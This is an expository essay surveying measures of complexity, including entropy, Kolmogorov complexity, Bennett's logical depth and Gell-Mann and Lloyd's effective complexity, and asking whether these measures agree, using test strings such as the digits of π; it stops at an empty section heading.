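# Non-equivalent measures of complexity and integrated information

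## What a measure of complexity is for, and why agreement between measures matters

A measure of complexity assigns a number to an object or process, and a higher number should mean that the thing is more complex. Physicists, computer scientists and biologists have proposed dozens of such measures since the 1980s, and the same string of digits can rank near the top on one and near the bottom on another. Integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, has a similar problem with a single quantity, Φ, which has had four incompatible definitions since 2004. Researchers who try to measure optimization and agency face it too. A formal definition is supposed to capture a concept that people already had, so when definitions conflict, it is unclear whether any of them does.

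In the notebook page *Complexity Measures*, the statistician Shalizi (1999, updated since) lists some questions that require a good measure of complexity. Are humans more complex than whales, or than termite mounds? Is any organism more complex than a hurricane? Have living things grown more complex over time? To answer any of these, a biologist would need a number that means the same thing for a termite mound as for a hurricane.

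The physicist Seth Lloyd went looking for such a number in 1986 or 1987, when he was a doctoral student. His supervisor, Heinz Pagels, had suggested that they invent a formula whose value one could read off like a hand-held scanner in *Star Trek*. Lloyd says in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 249* that he spent a month in the basement of the MIT library collecting published measures. He then gave a talk at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for the study of complex systems, called "31 Measures of Complexity", after the ice-cream chain with 31 flavours. Nearly every field had measures that worked well within it but were hard to apply elsewhere. Computer scientists count the logical operations that a program needs, for instance, but it is unclear what the equivalent count would be for a bacterium's metabolism.

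The journalist John Horgan made the number 31 well known. In *From Complexity to Perplexity* (1995), he reported "at least 31" definitions on Lloyd's list and took them as a sign that the field had trouble saying what it studied. Lloyd published the list later, as *measures of complexity* (2001) in *Control Systems Magazine*, and by then it had grown. Horgan's later Scientific American post, *Can Engineers and Scientists Ever Master "Complexity"?*, gives more than 40 definitions, and Kevin Kelly gives 42 on his site, The Technium. Nobody seems to have kept an official count after that, but Wiesner and Ladyman (2020), in *Measuring complexity*, describe the list as still growing, and Shalizi has the impression of a new proposal every few months.

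### Entropy, mutual information and program length

Most of the proposals draw on three older quantities. The first is Shannon entropy, which the engineer Claude Shannon introduced for the study of communication. It is the average uncertainty, in bits, about the outcome of a random variable $X$:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x P(x)\,\log_2 P(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. With $N$ possible outcomes, the entropy is highest, at $\log_2 N$, when all of them are equally likely. Entropy is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to learn the outcome with the best strategy. For a process that produces one symbol after another, the corresponding quantity is the entropy rate $h$, the uncertainty about the next symbol that remains when the whole past is known. Fair coin flips have an entropy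 rate of 1 bit per flip. The sequence 010101… has a rate of zero because its past determines the next digit.

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) + H(Z) - H(Y,Z)$$

Here $H(Y,Z)$ is the entropy of the two variables together. Suppose $Y$ is a fair coin flip and $Z$ is a copy of it. Each has 1 bit of entropy and the pair also has 1 bit, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If $Z$ is a separate fair flip, the pair has 2 bits and the mutual information is zero. If $Z$ copies $Y$ nine times in ten and is its opposite otherwise, the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

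Both of these quantities belong to probability distributions. Strictly speaking, a single finished string has no Shannon entropy; the source that produced it does. Kolmogorov complexity applies to the string itself. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs a string $x$ on a fixed universal computer $U$ and then stops:

$$K_U(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}$$

A string of a thousand repetitions of "01" has a short program, "print 01 a thousand times". A string of two thousand coin flips almost never has one, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than $2^{n-k}$ programs are more than $k$ bits shorter than an $n$-bit string, and each outputs at most one string, so fewer than one in $2^k$ of the $n$-bit strings has a program that short. For $k=10$, that is less than one in a thousand. For nearly all strings, then, the shortest program amounts to "print the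 following" and the string itself.

The computer has to be fixed in advance. Grassberger (2012), in *Randomness, Information, and Complexity*, a survey first presented in 1989, points out that one cannot take the minimum over all computers, because for any string somebody could build a machine that prints it on the input "0", and every string would then have a complexity of 1. Switching from one universal computer to another changes the complexity of every string by at most a constant that does not depend on the string, because any universal computer can imitate any other with an emulation program of some length $c$. A more serious limitation is that no algorithm computes $K$ for all strings, so in practice people use compression programs, which give upper bounds.

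### The trouble with noise

Shannon entropy and Kolmogorov complexity both take their highest values on pure noise. Entropy peaks when every outcome is equally likely, and Kolmogorov complexity peaks for strings without any pattern, which no program shorter than the string can produce. The two measures are closely related, because for nearly all sequences from a given random source, Kolmogorov complexity per symbol approaches the source's entropy rate as the sequence grows.

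Few people are willing to call noise complex. Horgan gives the example of a team of typing monkeys, whose output has a higher Kolmogorov complexity than *Finnegans Wake*. Shalizi says of Kolmogorov complexity that "it's really telling us what's random, not what's complicated". Grassberger uses three square patterns: a regular one, an intricate one, and one from a random number generator. Nobody picks the regular pattern as the most complex. Some people hesitate between the other two, but they usually stop calling the random pattern complex once they hear how it was made. Grassberger explains that no one cares about the exact position of the dots in the random square. People see it as a typical member of the class of random patterns, which takes one line to describe. He thinks the length of the shortest description is a perfectly reasonable measure of complexity where each symbol matters,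 as in a well-written computer program, but not for the weather or a drop of liquid.

Mutual information avoids this objection. It is zero for two independent variables, however random each is, and for two variables that never change. But it is defined for a pair of variables, so using it to measure one object's complexity requires first choosing how to divide the object in two.

Researchers concluded from such examples that a measure of complexity should be low for both perfect order and pure randomness, a requirement most later proposals share. Crutchfield, Feldman and Shalizi (1999), in *Comment on "Simple Measure for Complexity"*, call it the "one-hump" criterion, after the shape of the curve of complexity plotted against disorder. Feldman (2006), in *Some Thoughts on Complexity Measures*, notes that people often use this curve as the central criterion for defining complexity. He is sceptical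 of doing so because his own plots for several families of model systems show no common curve.

*Finding the Edge of Chaos in a Ferromagnet* (2026) still uses this requirement. It applies image compression to the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that line up when cold and point at random when hot. Its score is the difference in compressibility between an image of the grid and a shuffled version of that image. As hoped, the score peaks near the temperature at which the magnets change from one regime to the other. But it is also high for simple periodic patterns, which the paper counts as a failure, arguing that a meaningful measure should be low for them too.

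That judgement depends on what counts as perfect order. *Measures of Statistical Complexity* (Feldman and Crutchfield, 1998) compares a sequence that repeats a single symbol with one that repeats only after 1,729 steps. Both have an entropy rate of zero, since both become fully predictable, but the longer cycle takes far more memory to produce. Both sequences must score zero if "ordered" means having zero entropy rate, but only the constant sequence must if it means needing no memory to produce.

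### How little the requirement settles

Suppose that everyone did agree on the two ends. This would still leave infinitely many measures to choose from. Shiner, Davison and Landsberg, whose proposal Crutchfield and colleagues were criticizing, define disorder $\Delta$ as a system's entropy divided by its maximum possible entropy, so that it runs from 0 to 1, and then define complexity as

$$\Gamma_{\alpha\beta} = \Delta^{\alpha}(1-\Delta)^{\beta}$$

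For every positive $\alpha$ and $\beta$, this is zero at $\Delta = 0$ and $\Delta = 1$ and has a single peak between them, at $\Delta = \alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=3$, the peak is at 0.25, and a system with disorder 0.25 scores about nine times as high as one with disorder 0.75. If the exponents are exchanged, the second system scores about nine times as high as the first, and the requirement doesn't favour either choice.

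The members of this family also share a defect. Each depends only on a system's disorder, so two equally disordered systems must get the same score, even if one consists of unrelated parts and the other of intricately correlated ones. Feldman and Crutchfield found the same defect in a repaired version of an earlier measure. López-Ruiz, Mancini and Calbet had multiplied the entropy $H$ by a "disequilibrium" $D = \sum (P - 1/N)^2$, the squared distance of the probabilities from uniform. The product is zero for both perfect order and complete randomness, but between these extremes it changes oddly with system size. For independent coins that each land heads nine times in ten, Feldman and Crutchfield's formula gives 0.60 for three coins, 0.81 for six, and only 0.04 for thirty. In their view, a set of unrelated coins has no structure and should score zero, and if it must score something, six coins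 should score at least twice as much as three. They replaced $D$ with a better-behaved distance and got a quantity that, for large systems, is proportional to $h(1-h)$. It grows sensibly with system size but still depends only on randomness.

Entropy once had a comparable problem. Grassberger observes that two natural conditions, a value of zero when the outcome is certain and a maximum when all outcomes are equally likely, do not single out Shannon's formula, because the whole family of Rényi entropies also meets them. Shannon's formula follows only with a further condition, that information can be delivered in pieces without loss. This means that the entropy of a pair equals the entropy of one member plus the average entropy that remains in the other once the first is known. Complexity researchers have conditions for the two extremes but have not agreed on a third condition.

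Feldman and Crutchfield doubt that anyone who asks only for the two end conditions needs a new measure, because physics and information theory already supply many functions that vanish at both ends, including mutual information. They want anyone who proposes a measure to explain clearly what its value means and which questions it should help to answer. This seems right, though it does not guarantee a single best measure, because two measures can both have clear interpretations and still conflict.

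### The argument from agreement

If researchers who start from different intuitions about a concept arrive at the same formal definition, or at equivalent ones, the definition probably captures something real and not just one person's starting point. Chen calls this a confluence argument. The standard successful example is Turing computability. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proposed exact definitions to replace the informal idea of an effective method. The two definitions look very different, but *The Church-Turing Thesis*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that they pick out the same set of functions.

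The argument requires measures that were developed independently. Some authors deliberately designed their measures to be zero for both order and randomness, so the fact that those measures share this feature is no evidence of anything. The evidence is also weaker when measures share an author or one is based on another. Lloyd helped develop two of the best-known measures, thermodynamic depth and effective complexity, and he describes thermodynamic depth as a physical analogue of Charles Bennett's logical depth. A theorem connecting any two of these three measures would still be worth having, but it would be weaker evidence than a theorem connecting measures developed independently.

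It also needs a clear definition of equivalence. Equivalent measures can give different numbers, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do, but the permitted difference has to be stated. From here on, two measures are equivalent if they agree on every object up to a stated rescaling and a stated small error. Kolmogorov complexity on two universal computers meets this standard, with the emulation constant as the error. A constant of a few thousand bits is negligible for a string of a billion digits but makes the comparison useless for a string of twenty. If the error may grow as large as the measure's whole range, any two measures count as equivalent.

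The words "on every object" matter because two measures can agree on almost all objects and still differ on exactly the ones people care about. Strings picked uniformly at random nearly all have high complexity, so testing on them would make most measures look alike. *Beyond Typical Strings* (2026) instead samples strings across the full range of one measure, scores them with a second, and then repeats the procedure with the measures swapped. Differences between measures show up mainly among low-complexity strings, which uniform sampling almost never reaches.

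When measures disagree, some of them may be wrong, or the word "complexity" may cover several things. Grassberger holds that we should not expect a unique measure, and he rejects the common view that the correct definition is just waiting to be found. Shiner, Davison and Landsberg, in their *Response to Comments on "Simple Measure for Complexity"*, see many useful roles for measures and leave open the possibility of an eventual consensus. It helps to know how serious a given disagreement is before choosing between these views.

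### Three grades of disagreement

The mildest disagreement is between measures that give different numbers but rank all objects in the same order. Ecologists sometimes express the diversity of a habitat as $2^{H}$ instead of the entropy $H$. As Wiesner and Ladyman explain, $2^{H}$ is the number of equally common species that would have the same entropy. Ten equally common species have an entropy of 3.32 bits and a $2^{H}$ of 10. Both measures rank any two habitats in the same order, and converting one scale to the other removes the disagreement.

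The disagreement is more serious when two measures rank objects differently. For example, $\Delta(1-\Delta)^3$ is higher for a system with disorder 0.25 than for one with disorder 0.75, while $\Delta^3(1-\Delta)$ is higher for the second system. Rescaling can't fix this, because stretching or squeezing a scale never changes which of two values is higher. Two such measures could give opposite answers to the question of whether whales are more complex than termite mounds. However, both formulas are zero for the same systems, so they could still be seen as weighting the same ingredients differently.

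Disagreement over which objects score zero is the best evidence that two measures of complexity concern different properties. Consider a long run of independent flips of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Its entropy rate $h$ is 0.47, so its complexity as measured by $h(1-h)$ is 0.249, just below the maximum of 0.25. But its complexity as measured by the mutual information between any two parts of the run is exactly zero. For measures based on program length, "zero" has to mean "no more than a fixed constant", since even the simplest string needs some program.

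### Three test strings

In his interview with The Jim Rutt Show, Lloyd uses three strings of a billion binary digits that make such comparisons concrete: a billion ones, the results of a billion fair coin flips, and the first billion binary digits of π. The table gives their values on the two measures that are highest for random noise. The entropy column treats each string as a sample from an unknown source and estimates the entropy rate from how often each digit, pair of digits and longer block occurs, using only blocks much shorter than the string.

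| String | Estimated entropy rate | Kolmogorov complexity |
|---|---|---|
| A billion ones | 0 bits per digit | roughly 30 bits plus a constant, at most |
| A billion fair coin flips | 1 bit per digit | about a billion bits, almost certainly |
| First billion binary digits of π | 1 bit per digit | roughly 30 bits plus a constant, at most |

The 30 bits encode the number one billion, the count at which the program stops. The constant covers the rest of the program and is larger for π than for the ones.

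The ones and the coin flips are the two extremes in the shared requirement, and a measure that meets it must give both a low score. The two columns of the table conflict for π, because its digits pass any statistical test for randomness, yet a short program prints them all. Grassberger attributes the conflict to a difference in the task. Kolmogorov complexity concerns the *first* billion digits of π, which are identified by their position, while the entropy rate concerns a typical stretch of digits from anywhere in the expansion. A program for such a stretch must also include its starting point.

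The requirement seems to call for a low score on the digits of π whether we group them with the perfectly ordered strings, because a short program generates them, or with the coin flips, because of their block frequencies. But π is not as obviously simple as the other two strings, since computing its digits from their brief definition takes a great deal of arithmetic.

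## Logical depth, the running time of the shortest programs

Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, proposed in papers of 1986 and 1988 to measure complexity by the amount of such computation, and called the measure logical depth. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016), a survey, quotes his reasoning. Bennett located the value of a message in the work "which its receiver is saved from having to repeat". An ephemeris, a table of the positions of the moon and planets on every day of a century, holds no more information than the equations of motion and the starting positions, but it saves its owner from calculating them. A list of coin flips holds a lot of information but saves nobody any calculation.

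Bennett extended logical depth to physical objects. In *Complexity in the Universe*, he says a fossil is deep because it is plausible only as the by-product of a long evolution. Depth is defined in terms of programs because a program that outputs an object's description resembles a theory that explains the object. By Occam's razor, the shortest program is the most plausible explanation, so its running time is the number of steps in the object's most plausible history.

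### Why the single shortest program is not enough

Bennett considered defining depth as the running time of the shortest program but rejected this definition as unstable, because the shortest program depends on the choice of universal computer and a program a few bits longer may run vastly faster. In *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2013) proved that for some strings of $n$ bits, one extra bit of program length can save an amount of time that grows faster than any computable function of $n$. The shortest program for such a string can take longer than any computable function of $n$, while a program that simply contains the string prints it in about $n \log n$ steps. Only about $n$ one-bit increases in length separate the two programs, so at least one increase must save that much time.

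The usual remedy is to let every program close to the shortest compete, and to take the fastest. Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, use this simple version, with a significance parameter of $c$ bits:

$$\text{depth}_c(x) = \min\{\,\text{time}(p) : U(p)=x,\ |p| \le K(x)+c\,\}$$

Raising $c$ admits more programs, so it never increases the depth. A string therefore has a curve of depths, which shows how much running time each extra bit of program saves. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, also reads the curve in reverse, setting a limit on work and asking how long a description must be to produce the output within it.

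Bennett's own version differs in a way that is easy to miss:

$$D_s(x) = \min\{\,\text{time}(p) : U(p)=x,\ |p| - K(p) < s\,\}$$

This definition compares the program $p$ with the shortest program that outputs $p$ itself. A program counts if it is almost incompressible, even if it is much longer than the shortest program for $x$. In his essay *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), Bennett explains that a program compressible by $s$ bits contains $s$ bits of ad hoc assumptions. An object is deep if every program that outputs it quickly contains such assumptions.

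Why let in long programs at all? Suppose that a string has one program of $n$ bits and also $2^k$ different programs of $n+k$ bits. Someone who types programs by tossing a coin will hit the first with probability $2^{-n}$, and will hit one of the others with the same total probability, $2^k \times 2^{-(n+k)}$. Bennett thought that the two cases deserved equal weight. He also gave a version of depth based directly on this experiment. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that a program typed at random outputs $x$, and let $P_t(x)$ be the probability that it does so within $t$ steps. Then $x$ is $t$-deep with $b$ bits of confidence if

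$$\frac{P_t(x)}{P(x)} < 2^{-b}$$

This works like a significance test. With $b=20$, fewer than one in a million of the random computations that produce $x$ are fast, so we can reject the hypothesis that $x$ had a short history.

The probability version nearly matches Bennett's incompressible-program version. For the same running time, their significance parameters differ by a term that grows roughly as the logarithm of $s$. The simple version may differ more, because a string could have many long, fast programs but no short, fast one. Such a string would be deep on the simple version and shallow on the other two. Bennett thought such strings might exist but could not prove that they do. A short program can replace the many long ones by searching through them, but the search may take exponentially more time. *Algorithmic statistics* can treat all the versions as equivalent because it measures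 time on a scale so coarse that an exponential increase makes little difference. At realistic running times, Antunes and colleagues call the underlying question a major open problem, so it is unsettled whether even these versions of Bennett's idea are equivalent.

### Ones, coin flips and π

Writing out a billion digits takes about a billion steps whatever the digits are, so a billion-digit string is deep only if producing it takes far longer than that. The billion ones are shallow because a short loop prints them in about a billion steps. The coin flips are shallow because the program that contains and prints them is already close to the shortest, and it runs fast. Logical depth therefore meets the requirement of a low score at both extremes without a formula designed to vanish there.

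The digits of π are the standard example of a deep string. In his interview with The Jim Rutt Show, Lloyd explains their depth with the ancient Greek method of drawing one regular polygon inside a circle and another around it. If $a$ and $b$ are the perimeters of the outer and inner polygons around a circle of diameter 1, doubling the number of sides gives new perimeters

$$a' = \frac{2ab}{a+b}, \qquad b' = \sqrt{a'b}$$

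and π always lies between them. The program is very short, but each doubling shrinks the error only by a factor of about four, which adds two binary digits. A billion digits take 500 million doublings, each with a division and a square root on numbers a billion bits long.

In the mid-1970s Richard Brent and Eugene Salamin independently found a much faster method, based on work by Gauss and Legendre. It repeatedly replaces two numbers by their average and the square root of their product, while keeping track of a correction term. Each round roughly doubles the number of correct digits, so fewer than 30 rounds are enough for a billion digits. The program, including a fast routine for multiplying huge numbers, is perhaps a few thousand bits longer than the polygon program. If the significance parameter is at least that large, which is still tiny compared with a billion, the fast program counts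 toward the depth and the polygon program no longer matters. The running time then grows roughly as $n(\log_2 n)^2$, or about 900 steps per digit times a constant, and a desktop computer can produce the billion digits in minutes.

The digits of π are therefore much less deep than the polygon story suggests, and they are shallower still if an even faster short program exists. Bennett wrote only that the second million digits have "the possibility of being deep", and added that this was unproven.

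The choice of computer weakens the case further. One universal machine may need $t^2+4t+23$ steps to simulate what another does in $t$, so depth is machine-independent only up to a polynomial. Squaring a billion gives $10^{18}$, far more than the $10^{12}$ or so steps, times a constant, that π needs. Even the polygon method takes only polynomial time, so if any polynomial error is allowed, depth cannot separate the digits of π from the billion ones. The theory of infinite sequences leads to the same conclusion under a stricter definition. Bienvenu and Porter (2024), in *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth*, call a sequence strongly deep if, for every computable time limit, the shortest programs that run within the limit are longer than the shortest programs without a limit by an ever-growing margin. Bennett proved that no computable sequence is strongly deep, which rules out π because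 its digits are computable.

Some finite strings are provably deep, though. Bennett's example is the first $N$-bit string $x$ whose probability of being produced by a random program within $2^N$ steps is below $2^{-N/2}$. Such a string must exist, because at most $2^{N/2}$ strings can have a probability of $2^{-N/2}$ or more. This description is a program for $x$ of about $\log_2 N + c$ bits, so $P(x)$ is at least about $2^{-(\log_2 N + c)}$. The string is therefore $2^N$-deep with about $N/2 - \log_2 N - c$ bits of confidence. Finding it would take time doubly exponential in $N$, which is infeasible for strings of interesting length.

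Logical depth measures the computation already done to produce a string, not the computation that remains to be done with it. Two strings about the halting problem illustrate this. The first is a table that records whether each program up to some length eventually stops. The second consists of the leading digits of Chaitin's Omega, the probability that a random program stops, and contains the same information in exponentially less space. The table is deep, but Omega is shallow because its digits are incompressible, so the fastest near-shortest program just prints them. Extracting the table from Omega takes an immense computation, but that computation does not add to Omega's depth.

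### The slow growth law

Bennett also wanted a measure that could not rise quickly. He describes a flask of sterile nutrient that fills with bacteria after someone adds a single bacterium. The second law of thermodynamics would allow the same change without the first bacterium, yet nobody expects to see it. He concluded that another law, the slow growth law, must prevent organized complexity from appearing quickly, and he rejected measures that violate it. One such measure is mutual information, which jumps when a hammer shatters a piece of glass, because two samples of the fragments then contain many matching fracture surfaces.

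For logical depth the law is a theorem: a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. The main step of the proof is short for Bennett's version. Suppose that $x$ is shallow, so that some program $p$ outputs it in $d$ steps and is compressible by fewer than $s$ bits. Let $q$ be a short program that converts $x$ into $y$ in $r$ steps. Running $p$ and then $q$ produces $y$ in about $d+r$ steps. The combined program $qp$ cannot be very compressible, because a short description of it would also yield a short description of $p$:

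$$|qp| - K(qp) < s + |q| + \text{constant}$$

So $y$ has depth at most about $d+r$, at a significance only slightly larger than before. If the process also uses coin flips, they become part of the program, and only about one sequence of flips in $2^k$ makes the whole program compressible by a further $k$ bits.

The same argument fails for the simple version of depth. If $q$ discards most of the information in $x$, then $qp$ can be far longer than the shortest program for $y$, so its running time doesn't count in the simple version. Bennett's technical reason for preferring incompressible programs was a stronger slow growth law.

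Bienvenu and Porter give a new, shorter proof of the law for infinite sequences, where "fast" means that a computable function limits how much of the input the process reads for each stretch of output. They also prove that, even without such a limit, a computer with an endless supply of random bits has zero probability of producing a strongly deep sequence, however long it runs.

The law applies to an object as a whole, which can be deep even when its parts are shallow. Take a deep string $x$ and an equally long string of coin flips $r$, and let $y$ mark the positions where they differ. Since $y$ is as random as $r$, each is almost certainly shallow by itself. But $x$ can be recovered from the two in one pass, so the pair is deep. Depth can also disappear. A dead bacterium is probably still deep, but the carbon dioxide and water it decays into are shallow because they retain no evidence of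 its history.

### Applying depth to real objects

No algorithm computes logical depth. Given a short program for a string, one can in principle prove the string deep by an exhaustive search showing that no program of nearly minimal length produces it quickly, but the search takes exponential effort. Nobody can in general prove a string shallow, because a string that looks random may be the output of a short program that has not finished running. Bennett thinks this uncomputability matters little for theory. If a physicist can simulate a system in time $t$, the slow growth law implies that the system is unlikely to produce anything much deeper than $t$. Lower bounds on depth are harder to prove because they require ruling out every shortcut. Nobody has proved that a system with limited memory can produce a depth more than polynomial in that memory, because this depends on the open question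 of whether all problems solvable in polynomial memory are also solvable in polynomial time.

Bennett said that depth is reasonably robust only for messages longer than the few thousand bits needed to make one simple computer imitate another. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann replied that anyone interested in shorter messages would have to specify the computer, the language and the level of detail from the start.

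Depth is also hard to apply to physical systems because it counts computer steps. Bennett points out that an old rock contains evidence of its age, such as its isotope ratios, but is shallow if a computer can quickly simulate the ageing. This is a reasonable result for a measure of eventful history, but measuring the depth of anything more intricate requires a good simulation and a choice of computer. When Lloyd asked whether the pull-tab of a beer can is as complex as the civilization that made it, Bennett said the answer depends partly on whether the computer works serially or can simulate all of a civilization's activities in parallel. Thermodynamic depth, which Lloyd devised with Pagels, counts physical resources instead of computer steps.

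*Feasible Depth* weakens the definition of logical depth by replacing general programs with finite-state machines, which have a fixed amount of memory. Under this definition, trivial and random sequences are still shallow, deep sequences provably exist, and no finite-state process that preserves information can turn a shallow sequence into a deep one. *Derivation Depth as an Information Metric* (2026) instead counts the layers of inference between a stored set of statements and a conclusion. Under assumptions about how inference translates into machine time, it proves that this count is proportional to the logical depth of the conclusion given the stored statements.

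Zenil, Delahaye and Gaucherel (2010), in *Image Characterization and Classification by Physical Complexity*, tried to estimate the depth of images by compressing them as far as they could and timing the decompression. They treated the compressed file as a near-shortest program. They tested the method mainly on 56 black-and-white pictures, including faces, handwriting, circuit boards, fractals and computer-generated noise. They report that it gives a stable classification, and a finer one than compressed size alone. But ordinary compression programs find repetitions and uneven frequencies, and would miss the short program behind an image made from the digits of π. Decompression time is therefore a poor guide to the long computations that logical depth was meant to detect.

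Zenil, Marshall and Tegnér (2015), in *Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results*, estimated depth without using compression. They ran a sample of about 2.8 trillion small Turing machines, idealized computers with five internal states and two symbols, and recorded which strings the machines produced and how long they took. They estimated a string's depth as the running time of the smallest machine that produced it. They then applied these estimates, along with estimates of Kolmogorov complexity, to behavioural records from ants, fruit flies and rats. The results agreed with earlier findings in all three cases, including non-random flight in flies without any external stimulus, where Shannon entropy and compression did not. However, the sequences in such experiments are at most a few tens of symbols long, and Bennett expects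 depth to depend heavily on the choice of computer until strings reach a few thousand bits.

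## Effective complexity and sophistication, and how far they agree with logical depth

Around 1950, physicists expected the laws behind the energy levels of atomic nuclei to be extremely complex. They later came to believe that two simple theories, quantum chromodynamics and quantum electrodynamics, determine those levels, but half a century on the calculations were still too elaborate for computers to handle properly. Murray Gell-Mann concludes in *Simplicity and Complexity* (2001) that the energy levels have a great deal of logical depth but very little effective complexity. Logical depth is the running time of the fastest near-shortest program, so it reflects the work of calculating the energy levels from the theories, while effective complexity reflects the length of the theories.

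Gell-Mann and Lloyd set out effective complexity in *Information measures, effective complexity, and total information* (1996). They later described it as the length of a highly compressed description of an object's regularities, and thought it came closest to what people usually mean by complexity. Gell-Mann explains it with neckties, leaving out incidental features such as soup stains. The regularities of a tie with three repeating stripes take a few words to describe, while those of a hand-painted tie need a very long description.

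To separate an object's regularities from its incidental details, Gell-Mann treats the object as a member of an ensemble, a collection of possible objects with a probability for each. The members share the regularities and differ in the details. The object can then be described in two parts, first the ensemble and then the information that picks out the object within it. Effective complexity is the length of the first part alone.

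### Choosing the ensemble

Every object belongs to many ensembles, so the definition needs a rule for choosing one. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, made Gell-Mann and Lloyd's rule precise. They picture a scientist who has a single string $x$ and wants to guess the random process that produced it. A good theory should be simple, so $K(E)$, the length of the shortest program that computes the probabilities in the ensemble $E$, should be small. (The program must also compute the ensemble's entropy, because some computable ensembles have an entropy that no program can compute.) A good theory should also rule things out, so the entropy $H(E)$ should be small too. The sum of the two is the total information:

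$$\Sigma(E) = K(E) + H(E)$$

The theory must also make $x$ an unsurprising outcome. A string is typical for an ensemble if its probability is not much below $2^{-H(E)}$. In a long run of biased coin flips, for example, any ordinary outcome has roughly this probability.

No ensemble for which $x$ is typical can have a total much below $K(x)$. Given $E$, about $H(E)$ bits are enough to single out a typical string, so a program for $E$ plus those bits is a program for $x$. The ensemble that contains only $x$ reaches this minimum, because its entropy is zero and describing it amounts to describing $x$. Other ensembles often come close, and the simplest of them determines the effective complexity. With a significance parameter of $c$ bits,

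$$\text{EC}_c(x) = \min\{\,K(E) : x \text{ is typical for } E,\ \Sigma(E) \le K(x)+c\,\}$$

Suppose $x$ records a billion flips of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Its Kolmogorov complexity is about 469 million bits. The uniform ensemble on all billion-digit strings is simple, but its entropy of a billion bits makes the total far too large. The ensemble that contains only $x$ has the right total, but its description takes 469 million bits. A better choice gives equal probability to every billion-digit string with exactly as many heads as $x$. Two numbers describe it, the length and the number of heads, and its entropy is about 469 million bits, so its total is also close to $K(x)$. The effective complexity of $x$ is therefore at most about 60 bits plus a constant.

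### Sophistication

Andrei Kolmogorov had suggested a similar split in the 1970s, with a finite set of strings in the role of the ensemble. In the late 1980s Moshe Koppel used functions instead of sets, and he called the length of the regular part sophistication. In the simplified version that Antunes and colleagues use, a two-part description of $x$ consists of a program $p$ and data $d$:

$$\text{soph}_c(x) = \min\{\,|p| : p \text{ halts on every input},\ U(p,d)=x \text{ for some } d,\ |p|+|d| \le K(x)+c\,\}$$

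The definition requires $p$ to halt on every input because otherwise $p$ could be a general interpreter and $d$ the shortest program for $x$, and every string would have the same small sophistication.

Using sets, probability distributions or functions as models gives nearly the same values, which agree to within a term of order $\log n$ for strings of $n$ digits if the significance parameter may shift by a similar amount. Bédard (2020), in *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication*, adds that the rule for choosing the model also matters little. The model that gives the shortest two-part description, the smallest set of a given complexity that contains the string, and the set in which the string is most typical all encode the same information to within logarithmic terms.

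This similarity is some evidence that the definition is not one person's invention, since Kolmogorov was thinking about statistics, while Gell-Mann and Lloyd drew on a puzzle in the physics of entropy. But the similarity is not very surprising, because both approaches start from a two-part description with the shortest possible total length.

### The test strings, and a string with a repeated block

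Effective complexity and sophistication are low for all three test strings. For the billion ones and the digits of π, the ensemble that contains only the string is simple. Effective complexity exceeds Kolmogorov complexity by at most $c$, so both strings score at most roughly 30 bits plus a constant. For the coin flips, the uniform ensemble on billion-digit strings has an entropy of a billion bits, and describing it takes only the number one billion. Its entropy plus the length of its description is close to $K(x)$, so the flips also score at most roughly 30 bits plus a constant. Both measures therefore meet the requirement of low values for order and noise, and they give π a low value however long its digits take to compute.

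A less obvious case is a string that repeats one block of a million coin flips a thousand times. Its Kolmogorov complexity is about a million bits. The ensemble that contains only this string takes about a million bits to describe and has no entropy. The ensemble of all strings that repeat some million-digit block a thousand times takes very few bits to describe and has an entropy of a million bits. The sum of description length and entropy is nearly the same for both, so the definition selects the ensemble with the shorter description, and the string's effective complexity is tiny. Someone copying a necktie with a repeated motif, though, would more likely think of the motif as part of the pattern.

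Ay and colleagues proved that for every length $n$, some string has an effective complexity close to $n$. These strings are not typical of any simple set. But nobody can produce a verified example, which *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces to a theorem by Gregory Chaitin. For any formal system of proof there is a constant $L$, often no more than a few thousand bits, such that the system cannot prove of any specific string that its Kolmogorov complexity exceeds $L$. A proof of high sophistication would also prove high Kolmogorov complexity, so the same limit applies.

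### Which regularities count

The philosopher James McAllister objected in 2003 that an object has no unique effective complexity. If a string represents something physical, such as a set of measurements, its effective complexity depends on the investigators' interests. If the string has no interpretation, he argued, the value is close to zero, equal to the Kolmogorov complexity, or arbitrary, depending on the criterion that picks out the regular part. He concluded that effective complexity is not a suitable measure of information content.

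Gell-Mann had already accepted that the choice of features is "to some extent subjective". He wrote that a dry cleaner may see the pattern of a tie as incidental and the stains as a crucial regularity. Ay and colleagues build this dependence into their definition through constraints, which exclude some ensembles from consideration. They imagine a scientist who thinks it important that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, is about 1/137. This scientist accepts only theories of the universe that predict a value close to this, and so tends to find a higher effective complexity than a colleague who considers the value an accident.

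Constraints never lower the effective complexity, because they only remove candidates, but they can raise it greatly. If every member of the ensemble must repeat the particular million-digit block in the earlier example, the string's effective complexity rises from a few dozen bits plus a constant to about a million bits.

Céspedes and Fuentes (2019), in *Effective complexity*, agree with McAllister that the values are not unique, but think a properly defined context could in principle fix a single value. In their view, effective complexity describes something about the investigation as well as the object.

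McAllister's charge of arbitrariness is less convincing for strings without an interpretation. Ay and colleagues state their criterion, and several other reasonable criteria give nearly the same result. A theorem by Nikolay Vereshchagin and Paul Vitányi also implies that some strings have values far from both zero and their Kolmogorov complexity. However, values close to zero are much more common than the existence of these strings suggests.

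### A threshold for depth

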